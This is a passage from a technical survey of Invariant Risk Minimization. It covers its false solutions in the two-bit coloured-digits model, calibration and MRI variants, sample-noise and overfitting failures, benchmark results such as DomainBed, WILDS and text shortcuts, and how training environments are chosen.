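In the coloured-digits task, a network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images whose colour also predicts the label, but unreliably. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce this task to two bits of input. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X₁ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability α

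X₂ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability β

X₁ stands for the digit and X₂ for the colour. The flips are independent, α is the same in every environment, and β varies. The loss is half the squared error.

In the original task, α is 0.25 and the training environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. ERM relies on the colour, so in a test environment with β = 0.9 it predicts the wrong sign 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always predicting 0. The invariant predictor, 0.5·X₁, has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. Ideal IRM selects it, and so does the linear form of IRM, which requires the IRMv1 penalty to be exactly zero in every training environment.

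The two versions of IRM part ways when the digit is more reliable. With α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the results are as follows:

| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
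| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The linear form relies on the colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is higher. (Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the predictions they list for it give 0.30.)

The next table shows why the penalty misses this. It compares the linear form's predictions with the average label in each training environment.

| Input | Prediction | Average label, β = 0.2 | Average label, β = 0.25 |
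|---|---|---|---|
| digit +1, colour +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| digit +1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

In both environments, the prediction is too high when the two bits agree and too low when they disagree. Multiplying every prediction by slightly more than 1 would reduce the second error and increase the first, and the two effects cancel exactly. The derivative is therefore zero, although the average label for a given prediction differs between the environments. The predictor would fail IRM's original definition, which requires these averages to be equal.

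Kamath and colleagues include a calculation by Bottou that shows when such false solutions exist. Write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The rule w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has zero penalty in an environment if

w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·a·b = w₁·a + w₂·b

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves 2·w₁·w₂·a = w₂. If w₂ is zero, then w₁ is either 0 or a, which gives the two invariant predictors. Otherwise w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)). These extra solutions exist only if a² exceeds ½, which means α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The problem cannot appear in the original task because its α of 0.25 lies between these limits.

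Adding more environments does not help, because the derivative is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. The linear form selects the false solution whenever the average β in training is below about 0.29. Raising λ makes matters worse here, because it moves IRMv1 steadily from the ERM solution towards the false one.

However, the false solutions always give the digit more weight than the colour, so the sign of the prediction still follows the digit. In the example, ERM, ideal IRM and the linear form are all 90% accurate in every environment. Their confidence differs, which matters to a user who acts on the predicted probability but not to one who needs only the label. A similar failure occurs with cross-entropy when α is below 0.077. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits using the table's settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same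 test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour separately.

### Calibration and MRI

One repair restores the comparison that the single multiplier omits. A predictor is calibrated in an environment if, among the examples that receive a given prediction, the average label equals that prediction. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) shows that, for squared loss, ideal IRM is equivalent to requiring calibration in every environment. The same holds for cross-entropy once the model has converted its scores into probabilities. In the two-bit example, only 0.8·X₁ and "always predict 0" meet this requirement.

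Calibration needs more data than IRMv1's penalty. It imposes a separate condition for each value of the prediction, so every environment must have enough examples at each value, whereas IRMv1 estimates a single number per environment. Calibration also has every weakness of the invariance principle, because it is the same requirement in another form.

Huh and Baidya propose a different condition, which they call MRI (for "Mirror Reflected IRM"). With squared loss, IRMv1 requires E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²] in each environment. Both sides may change from one environment to the next, so the equation can hold everywhere without anything staying constant. The practical version of MRI compares the environments directly:

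E₁[f(X)·Y] = E₂[f(X)·Y]

In the two-bit example, this constraint becomes w₁·a + w₂·b₁ = w₁·a + w₂·b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the values of b in the two environments. Since b₁ and b₂ differ, w₂ must be zero, which makes 0.8·X₁ the rule with the lowest loss. For linear models, the constraint is linear in the weights and the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck near zero as it can with IRMv1.

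MRI assumes that the distributions of the label and of the stable features are the same in every environment. The river model with varying noise (Example 1) violates this assumption. There, E[X₁Y] is σ² and E[X₂Y] is 2σ², so the rule a·X₁ + b·X₂ satisfies the constraint only if 10·(a + 2b) = 20·(a + 2b), which means a + 2b = 0. Every such rule is uncorrelated with the height of the river, and the best of them always predicts 0. IRMv1 can find the rule "predict X₁", which MRI rules out.

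The restricted condition gives the right answer in the original coloured-digits setting and in Example 1, so Huh and Baidya's conclusion that no meaningful form of invariance survives once IRM restricts w is too strong. Their experiments suggest that part of IRMv1's poor record comes from optimisation. They replaced the fixed penalty with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a correction term that grows while a constraint is violated and so does not need a huge λ. On images with a coarse wave pattern as the stable feature and a fine one as the spurious feature, this raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 52% to 77%. MRI reached about 86% with either method.

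### Several invariant predictors

Even ideal IRM selects among invariant predictors by training loss. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which this selects the wrong one. Two features, X₁ and X₂, each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label is +1 or −1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone. The best rule that uses both features changes between environments, so the useful invariant predictors are 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂.

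A feature value of 0 gives no information about the label. X₁ is non-zero two thirds of the time in every environment, but X₂ is non-zero with probability 2/3 − 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. The first rule therefore always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09·θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second rule, whose loss is lower (0.461 at θ = −0.1, for example). But as θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and the second rule's loss rises to 0.5, the same as for always predicting 0.

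This is consistent with the theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu, which uses a larger set of environments. Some of those environments break the relation between the label and X₂, so "0.3·X₂" would not be invariant across the set. Kamath and colleagues allow only environments that preserve both relations.

They note that a stricter requirement, that the joint distribution of label and feature be the same in every environment, would select X₁ here. An invariant predictor would then have the same loss in all of them. But no feature can meet this requirement if label frequencies differ between environments.

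### Features that settle the label

Bottou called invariance vacuous when the input fully determines the label, as with a clear picture of a cow. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) examine what IRM does in such problems. They call stable features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. They expect this to hold for most datasets that people label by looking at the input.

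Suppose the shape s is 1 for cows and 0 for camels, and the background g is 1 for green and 0 for beige. The background usually matches the animal, at a rate that varies between environments. The rule "cow if s + 0.5·g is greater than 0.75" is right for all four combinations of shape and background. It therefore has zero error, the lowest possible, in every training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint for classification error. Adding more environments of this kind would not exclude it. But if a new country had a background with g = 2, greener than any in training, a camel there would score 1 and the rule would label it a cow.

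Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classification with fully informative features, success in new environments depends on whether those environments contain new feature values. Their theorems assume that the stable features are bounded and that a gap separates the two classes. If every combination of stable and spurious features in the new environments could also occur in training, both ERM and IRM succeed. If the spurious features take new values, both can fail. If the stable features may take new values, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, because several boundaries between the classes fit the training data equally well but classify the new values differently. In linear regression, by contrast, enough training data determine the coefficients, which then apply to any input.

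For cases where only the spurious features take new values, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a preference for predictors whose output has low entropy. Entropy measures how much information a variable carries. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, shape and background together have an entropy of about 1.47 bits. Each alone has 1 bit, but only shape predicts the label without error. In practice, the method adds the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective as a third term, because variance limits entropy and is much easier to compute.

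The bottleneck can mislead if the stable features are only partially informative. In another example, the label depends on two random bits and some noise, while a single spurious bit predicts it more accurately in training. The two stable bits together have 2 bits of entropy and the spurious one has 1, so the bottleneck favours the spurious bit and the invariance penalty has to exclude it. The combined method therefore needs both terms, and the user has to balance them without knowing which kind of problem the data present. On one synthetic test with fully informative features and three environments, the combined method made no errors, while IRM had an error rate of 45%. With six environments, the combined method's error rate rose to 43%, while the bottleneck without the IRM penalty stayed at 2%.

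### Features that reveal the environment

A representation that identifies the environment can escape IRM's constraint, as the date stamps in World A showed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of the coloured digits that encourages this. The labels are 90% positive in one training environment and 10% positive in the other. Positive examples are mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, while negative examples are mostly red in both. The parameter ρ is the share of each group that has its usual colour.

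At ρ = 0.8, a rule that guesses the environment from the colour and then predicts the more common label there is 81.5% accurate in training, compared with 75% for a rule based on the digit's shape. It is only 35% accurate in the test environment. Because the colours overlap between environments, the colour rule only partly escapes IRM's constraint, and a network trained with IRM still made some use of shape. The network's test accuracy was 58%, compared with 73% for one that saw only grey images.

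Guo and colleagues add conditional matching as a second penalty. This penalises a feature that encodes the environment, because positive examples from the two environments then have different features. The second penalty raised accuracy at ρ = 0.8 to between 67% and 70%, depending on how they measured the mismatch. At ρ = 0.9, it gave no improvement over IRM's 49%. It also shares conditional matching's weakness in Example 1, where it would favour the gauge.

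### Noise from limited samples

The results so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, every measured correlation differs slightly from its true value, and Kamath and colleagues show how sensitive an exact constraint is to such errors. They take three two-bit environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in which the linear form of IRM finds the invariant predictor, and then change each flip rate by at most half a percentage point. Errors of this size are normal with 7,500 examples per environment, where the standard error of the digit's flip rate is about as large.

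After the change, the linear form selects "always predict 0". The three ellipses of zero-penalty rules originally met at both the origin and the invariant predictor, but after a slight shift they meet only at the origin. IRMv1 is robust to the noise while λ is moderate, but it jumps to the zero predictor when λ reaches roughly 10,000, by direct calculation for this example. Drawing two independent minibatches does not prevent the jump, because the error is in the dataset, not the choice of batch.

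The best λ therefore depends on the amount of data. A small λ lets the model use spurious features, while a large one forces it to fit accidents of the sample. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but they do not derive the rate. They also describe a result from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, a 2021 paper by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues. The method in that paper allows the derivative in each environment to differ from zero by a small tolerance. The paper bounds the number of examples the method needs for its loss in new environments to be close to what it would achieve with unlimited data. The bound covers sampling error but does not rule out the false solutions of the two-bit example.

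### Networks that fit every training example

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and the IRMv1 penalty then vanishes in every environment, whatever features the network uses. With squared loss, each example contributes (f(x) − y)·f(x) to the derivative in the penalty, up to a constant factor, which is zero when f(x) = y. With cross-entropy, an example classified correctly with margin m contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ), which is −0.27 at m = 1 but only −0.00045 at m = 10.

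Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some problems, no penalty can steer a model towards an invariant solution among those that fit the data. They study linear classifiers with many more inputs than training examples. The inputs contain a core signal with the same strength in every environment, a spurious signal whose strength θ varies, and random noise. In the settings they construct, any method that classifies every training example correctly with some margin will, with at least 99% probability, have an error of at least 50% in some environment.

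The proof shows that such a classifier is effectively a weighted sum of its training examples. With so many inputs, any part of the classifier that does not come from those examples is almost unrelated to either signal. To fit the examples from the environment where the spurious signal is strong, the sum must give them substantial positive weight, so the classifier uses the spurious signal too. A classifier that fits all the data using only the core signal exists in these settings, but the data do not contain enough information to find it.

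In a simulation with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 did better than ERM when there were few inputs. As the number of inputs grew, both methods fitted the training data perfectly and their accuracy in the worst environment became essentially the same.

Wald and colleagues propose training in two stages. The first uses half the data to fit a separate classifier for each of two environments. The second uses the other half to combine the classifiers' scores, subject to an invariance condition. The second stage chooses only two weights, so it cannot memorise its data. If the spurious signal has strength 1 in the first environment and −½ in the second, weights of ½ and 1 cancel it, while the core signals add up. Wald and colleagues prove that this method can achieve low error in every environment in settings where methods that fit all the data fail.

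The second stage has less data, and the environments must differ enough to allow cancellation. This stage can also discard most of what the first stage learned. In the simulation, the spurious signal had strength 1 in the larger environment and 0 in the smaller one, so exact cancellation gives no weight to the classifier trained on the larger environment. The proof covers only linear models, though Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to others. The proof also uses a condition closer to MRI's than to IRM's, requiring the average score of positive examples to be the same in both environments.

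## What the experiments found

The failures described so far show how badly IRMv1 can do, but not how often it does badly in practice. In experiments, IRMv1 has usually beaten ERM when the experimenters built the environments so that a known shortcut varied in strength between them. It has seldom beaten ERM by a clear margin on data collected from different places for other purposes.

### Synthetic regressions and coloured digits

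Arjovsky and colleagues first tried IRMv1 on a larger version of the river model, in which X₁ and X₂ have ten dimensions each. They ran eight variants. Half included a hidden variable that influenced X₁, Y and X₂, which violated the theory's assumption of independent noise, and half gave the learner only mixtures of the inputs. The three environments differed in the noise of Y or of X₂. IRMv1 estimated the coefficients better than ERM in every variant, mostly by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction, which tests subsets of variables, was so conservative that it rejected most inputs, including true causes. Three environments were enough for IRMv1, although Theorem 9 requires more than 12 for 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10.

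The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled MNIST digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, then swapped the colour of 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

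| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

No rule based on digit and colour can be more than 85% accurate on the two training environments together. The network trained with ERM exceeded this, so it must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its accuracy on the test images was far below chance.

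IRMv1 closed about nine tenths of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the greyscale model. Its accuracy was 3.9 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale model, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each score that the network gave. The curves for the different environments were closer together under IRMv1 than under ERM, but they separated at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had such scores for the penalty to detect the difference.

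Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. The digit predicts the label with 75% reliability in every environment, so a stable relation exists. Colour is more reliable than the digit in training, so ERM will rely on it. Colour is the only unstable feature, and its reliability differs between the training environments, so two environments are enough to show that it is unstable.

The reversal in the test environment matters just as much. A classifier that predicts from colour is less accurate than a perfect digit classifier only if more than 25% of the test images have the wrong colour. With 15% wrong colours, the colour classifier would be more accurate by 10 percentage points.

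The noise level also favours IRMv1, because the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found appear only when the digit predicts the label more reliably than it does here. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching features across environments separately for each label could in principle solve the task just as well, since digits and labels are equally frequent in all three environments. Colored MNIST is best read as a check that the algorithm can work on a neural network when its assumptions hold.

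### Tuning without the test environment

Results vary between training runs even on coloured digits, as expected with a non-convex objective. IRMv1's accuracy varied almost four times as much in the IRM Games experiments as in the table above.

How one chooses λ matters even more. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, examined this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They built DomainBed, a shared framework for testing 14 algorithms on seven image datasets. The datasets are Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST with rotated digits, and five sets of natural or drawn images: VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Terra Incognita, which contains Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures.

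For each dataset, the researchers held out one environment at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm, with λ for IRMv1 between 0.1 and 100,000, and repeated the whole search three times. They compared several ways of choosing among the trained models. One uses held-out images from the training environments. Another uses images from the test environment, which someone preparing for an unknown environment would not have.

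| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, model chosen on training environments | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Colored MNIST, model chosen on test environment | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Average of seven datasets, model chosen on training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| Average of seven datasets, model chosen on test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of test environment, only one of which reverses the relationship between colour and label. In that environment, both methods were only about 10% accurate when models were selected using the training environments, because this selection favours models that rely on colour. IRMv1's advantage on the task designed for it therefore depended on access to the test environment during model selection.

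None of the 14 algorithms beat ERM by more than one point on average. IRMv1 averaged 1.2 points below ERM, mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other six datasets, IRMv1 averaged 70.6% and ERM averaged 70.9%.

### What the natural benchmarks measure

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled WILDS from datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals or new camera locations. They found no consistent advantage for IRMv1. On the WILDS camera-trap pictures, it did much worse than ERM, with a macro F1 score of 15.1 against 31.0. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100, gives every species equal weight and is lowered by both missed animals and false identifications.

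Many of these datasets do not contain the kind of change that IRM addresses. In PACS, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a network trained on three of them has to recognise the same kinds of object in the fourth. The task is difficult because the inputs are unfamiliar. The picture alone determines the label, since a sketch of a dog is labelled "dog" whoever collects it, and Bottou calls invariance vacuous in this case.

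Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, where they classify domain generalisation as dealing with covariate shift. IRMv1's results on data with covariate shift count against it as a general-purpose method, but they are weak evidence about problems in which a spurious correlation changes between environments.

Tan and colleagues study a shift of the second kind, which they call provenance shift. Suppose one clinic contributes notes on patients selected for suspected drug abuse, and another contributes notes on an ordinary sample of patients. A classifier can learn to predict drug abuse from the first clinic's abbreviations, much as the pneumonia classifier used the metal token. This shortcut leads to wrong predictions once the first clinic also sends notes on other patients.

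To simulate the shift, they sampled three collections of text, each from two sources, so that the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. The main test set reversed this ratio. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm, chose among them using validation data and repeated the training with five random seeds. They scored each algorithm by its accuracy in the group where it was least accurate.

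| Worst-group accuracy under reversal (%) | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRMv1 | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Refitting the last layer | 85 | 35 | 58 | 60 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

IRMv1 scores 0 to 3 points higher than ERM, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds. One likely reason is that the label is more common in some sources than in others. IRM's definition then rules out even genuine evidence, as it did with the X-ray sign whose meaning depended on how common infection was.

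Tan and colleagues derive a different condition, that the prediction should be independent of the source given the label. Like conditional matching, it would keep such evidence. But the conditional version of adversarial training, which is designed to meet this condition, averaged only 56%, so the choice of condition cannot be the whole explanation.

Downsampling did best. It discards examples until the label is equally common in both sources, then pools the rest and trains on them in the ordinary way. It needs to know where each example came from, which supports Bottou's advice to keep a record of each example's source. But on this benchmark, that record was more useful for choosing which examples to pool than for computing an invariance penalty.

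Stopping training at a different point would not have helped ERM, because its accuracy under reversal never approached its accuracy on data like the training data. The size of the shift predicted accuracy under the shift well, but accuracy on data like the training data did not. A straight line relating the size of the shift to accuracy under it explained between 86% and 97% of the variation in the three collections. Tan and colleagues suggest that teams fit this line before deployment and then monitor how common the label is in each source.

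### Shortcuts in text

IRMv1 did far better in an experiment whose environments expose the shortcut. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three ways and applied each to three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and using plot descriptions to tell thrillers from romances.

For the first kind of shortcut, the researchers inserted a word chosen according to the label. In book reviews, for example, they put "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. For the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. For the third, they left the texts unchanged and selected those in which an existing property, such as the star rating or the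 length, correlated with the label. The test data reversed each relation.

| Accuracy under reversal (%), ERM / IRMv1 | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word chosen by the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine cases. On data like the training data, though, it was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate, because it relied less on a shortcut that still worked there. Even a small difference between the two training environments was often enough to reduce this reliance, and a larger difference generally helped. When the environments were identical, IRMv1 had no difference to use for detecting the shortcut.

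The middle row of the table deserves less confidence than the other two, for two reasons. First, Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the reversed data, the kind of selection that had favoured IRMv1 on Colored MNIST in DomainBed. Second, in the search they used to choose λ, ERM beat every version of IRMv1 in all twelve conditions with a hidden common cause, although they write that IRMv1 consistently outperformed ERM in this search.

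Another experiment used a shortcut that occurs naturally, the association between gender and profession in a collection of short biographies. The researchers formed ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and sampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the more common one for their profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test data it never was. They also flipped 25% of the training labels to make models more likely to rely on gender. IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% and improved every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are hard to tell apart, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

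The last experiment shows that a strong penalty can lower accuracy on unaltered data. Actors' names were inserted into 5% of film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman's in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. When the pairing was reversed, ERM was 57.4% accurate and IRMv1 with λ = 100 was 67.1% accurate. On unaltered reviews, however, ERM was more accurate, at 75.9% against 71.6%. The strong penalty also overcorrected, since inserting Sandler's name into positive reviews made the classifier more accurate on them. With λ = 10, IRMv1 relied on the names only a little less than ERM did, and its overall accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ERM.

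Earlier work on language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, fits this pattern. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found limited benefits from IRM when the environments were genres of text, and better results when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

### Drilling and recommendation

Applied studies seldom isolate the effect of the penalty so cleanly. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predict the severity of a damaging vibration in which a drill bit repeatedly sticks and then spins free. Sensors near the bit can measure the vibration but are expensive, so the model estimates its severity from 60 seconds of surface measurements. They trained on six wells and tested on three wells from other fields.

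Averaged over five runs, IRMv1's error was 11.8%, 7.0% and 6.5% lower than the baseline's on the three test wells. Adversarial training, which makes it hard to identify a well from its features, reduced the error by about 10% on average, slightly more than IRMv1. The test wells were new environments, so the result is encouraging. But the IRMv1 model also had several layers that the baseline lacked, which may account for some of the gain.

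Yahia and colleagues also adapted the baseline to each test well by retraining some of its layers on the first 10% of that well's labelled data. Its errors on the three wells were then 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100, compared with 0.120, 0.080 and 0.100 for IRMv1, which used no labels from the test wells. Where a few labels from the new environment are available, they may help more than an invariance penalty. Neither approach helps with vibrations that die out before reaching the surface, because the model's inputs then contain no trace of them.

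Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply risk extrapolation to product recommendation in *RMBRec*. They predict what customers will buy from records of what they have viewed, put in their baskets and bought. Their method treats each kind of behaviour as an environment and penalises differences in risk between them. They report that this penalty worked better than IRMv1. Removing it lowered the hit rate, which is how often a customer's latest purchase appeared among the top ten recommendations, by 9.6%, 12.2% and 5.7% on three datasets.

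The test used later purchases by the same customers, so it gives little evidence about new environments. Cai and colleagues also found that leaving out the basket data raised the hit rate by 22.3% on one dataset, where only 0.12% of purchases had a matching basket record. The penalty did not stop an environment almost unrelated to the task from misleading the model, and choosing the environments well made a bigger difference than the penalty.

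### Refitting the last layer

When a network relies on a shortcut, it may have failed to learn the stable features, or it may have learned them and given them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) tested the second possibility in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with ERM, froze all but the final layer and refitted that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

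One test used pictures of water birds and land birds, most in front of a matching background. Refitting the network's last layer raised accuracy in the worst group from about 75% to 93%. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer had relied too heavily on the background.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski reached a similar conclusion by refitting the last layer with data from the test environment. This isn't possible when the test environment is unknown, but it shows what the features contain. With the last layer refitted, features learned with ERM gave much higher accuracy than existing methods achieved, so they argued that the main obstacle was fitting a robust final predictor.

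IRMv1 may have done so well on the planted text shortcuts partly because Grunenwald and colleagues trained so few weights. They froze a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear layer on top of it, with 768 weights for each output. The experiments with inserted words used at least 70,000 training texts each, too many for a layer this small to memorise. The layer therefore avoids the problem that Wald and colleagues identified, in which a large network fits every example and the penalty vanishes. ERM and IRMv1 also used exactly the same features, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from how the two methods weight them. Grunenwald and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist if one trained the language model as well.

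Refitting the last layer requires data in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, and obtaining such data usually means labelling the shortcut. In Tan and colleagues' three collections of clinical and hate-speech data, refitting raised accuracy by 7 points in one and lowered it by 2 in another. Training the whole network on balanced data did better than refitting in all three, which suggests that the problem was not always limited to the last layer.

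The table sets the results side by side.

| Test | Type of shift | Training environments | Did IRM beat ERM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regressions | Noise levels change | 3, simulated | Yes |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label reverses | 2, built to expose the colour | Yes in the original test; in DomainBed, only with selection on the test environment |
| DomainBed's natural and drawn images | New styles, places or collections | 3 to 5 | No, on average |
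| WILDS | New hospitals, cameras and other natural changes | Varies by dataset | Not consistently |
| Text shortcuts (Grunenwald and colleagues) | Link between shortcut and label reverses | 2, built to expose the shortcut | Yes, with λ chosen on reversed data |
| Provenance shift (Tan and colleagues) | Label frequencies of two sources reverse | 2 sources | By 2 points on average, within the spread between runs |
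| Drilling (Yahia and colleagues) | New wells | 6 wells | Yes, by about 8%, but with a different network |
| Recommendation (Cai and colleagues) | Later purchases by the same customers | 3 or 4 kinds of behaviour | A related penalty helped, but the test used no new environment |

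## Where environments come from

IRM did best in experiments where the researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments to expose it. Most teams instead have a dataset with no obvious divisions, or one with several columns (date, site, device, annotator) that could each be used to divide it. Some divisions help, some make no difference, and some lead IRM to learn the wrong predictor.

### Useful and harmful divisions

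*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) gives the main requirement for dividing data into environments: given the stable feature, the label must be independent of the environment. This is a form of IRM's invariance condition. For the division to be useful, the relationship between the spurious feature and the label must also differ between environments, because otherwise there is no change to detect.

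A simplified version of the coloured digits has two shapes, two colours and two labels. In the pool, shape matches the label in 75% of images and colour matches it in 85%, and the mismatches are independent. Shape is the stable feature, and colour is a consequence of the label. For each of five ways of dividing the pool in two, the table shows how often the label is 1 among images with shape 1 and among images with colour 1.

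| Division | Shape 1, first part | Shape 1, second part | Colour 1, first part | Colour 1, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| By original environment | 75% | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| By colour | 94% | 35% | 85% | no such images |
| By label | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| By whether colour matches the label | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0% |

Splitting data into random halves gives no information about which correlations are stable. In a finite sample, the correlations differ slightly between the halves by chance, but the difference is about as large for shape as for colour.

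Dividing the pool by colour would lead IRM to choose the same classifier as ERM, one that always follows colour. Among images with colour 1, shape points to the wrong label 6% of the time when the shape is 1 and 65% of the time when it is 0. In the pool, the rate is 25% for both shapes, so the division has made the error rate depend on shape. Shape alone now fails IRM's test. A representation that keeps both shape and colour passes it, because colour now identifies the environment, as the date stamps did in World A.

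Dividing by the label is worse still, since even a constant feature then has a different average label in each part. But a division can use the label without doing harm, as in the last row, which splits the data by whether the colour matches the label. Whether they match is unrelated to the shape and to the label itself, so shape has the same relationship to the label in both parts, while colour is always right in one and always wrong in the other. This is the best division in the table, but making it requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

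### Unshuffling a dataset

*Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) studies visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. A model can often guess the answer from the first few words of the question. In the VQA-CP dataset, the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set.

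Their training procedure differs from IRMv1. All environments share one network that extracts features, but each environment e has its own linear classifier W_e on top. Training minimises

Σ_e (loss of W_e in environment e) + λ · (variance of the W_e across environments)

The second term makes the classifiers more similar, which discourages the use of features that need different weights in different environments. For new data, the model uses the average of the classifiers. Teney and colleagues also divided the variance by the size of the weights, which made λ easier to tune.

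Environments for VQA-CP were built in two main ways. The first used the dataset's metadata, which assigns each question to one of 65 types, and distributed the types at random over 15 environments. The second clustered the questions by the words they contain and distributed the clusters in the same way, based on prior knowledge that a model should not rely heavily on a question's general form. The table gives accuracy on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

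| Accuracy (%) | Data like the training data | VQA-CP test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pool | 54.7 | 43.3 |
| Random environments | 53.3 | 43.5 |
| Clusters of questions | 54.1 | 46.4 |
| Question types | 53.9 | 47.6 |

Random environments gave almost no gain, as expected. Test accuracy fell to 39.1% without the variance penalty, so training several classifiers does not fully explain the gain.

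The result for question types overstates the method's benefit, because the makers of VQA-CP used the same types to construct the shift. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that using them "somewhat defeats the very objective" of the benchmark. The clusters, which gained 3 points, are a fairer test. Other clusterings failed, including one by answer, which amounts to dividing by the label. It is also unclear why the successful divisions work, because most question types occur in only one environment, and IRM's definition places no constraint on feature values that occur in only one. Teney and colleagues offer empirical evidence for their penalty but no guarantee.

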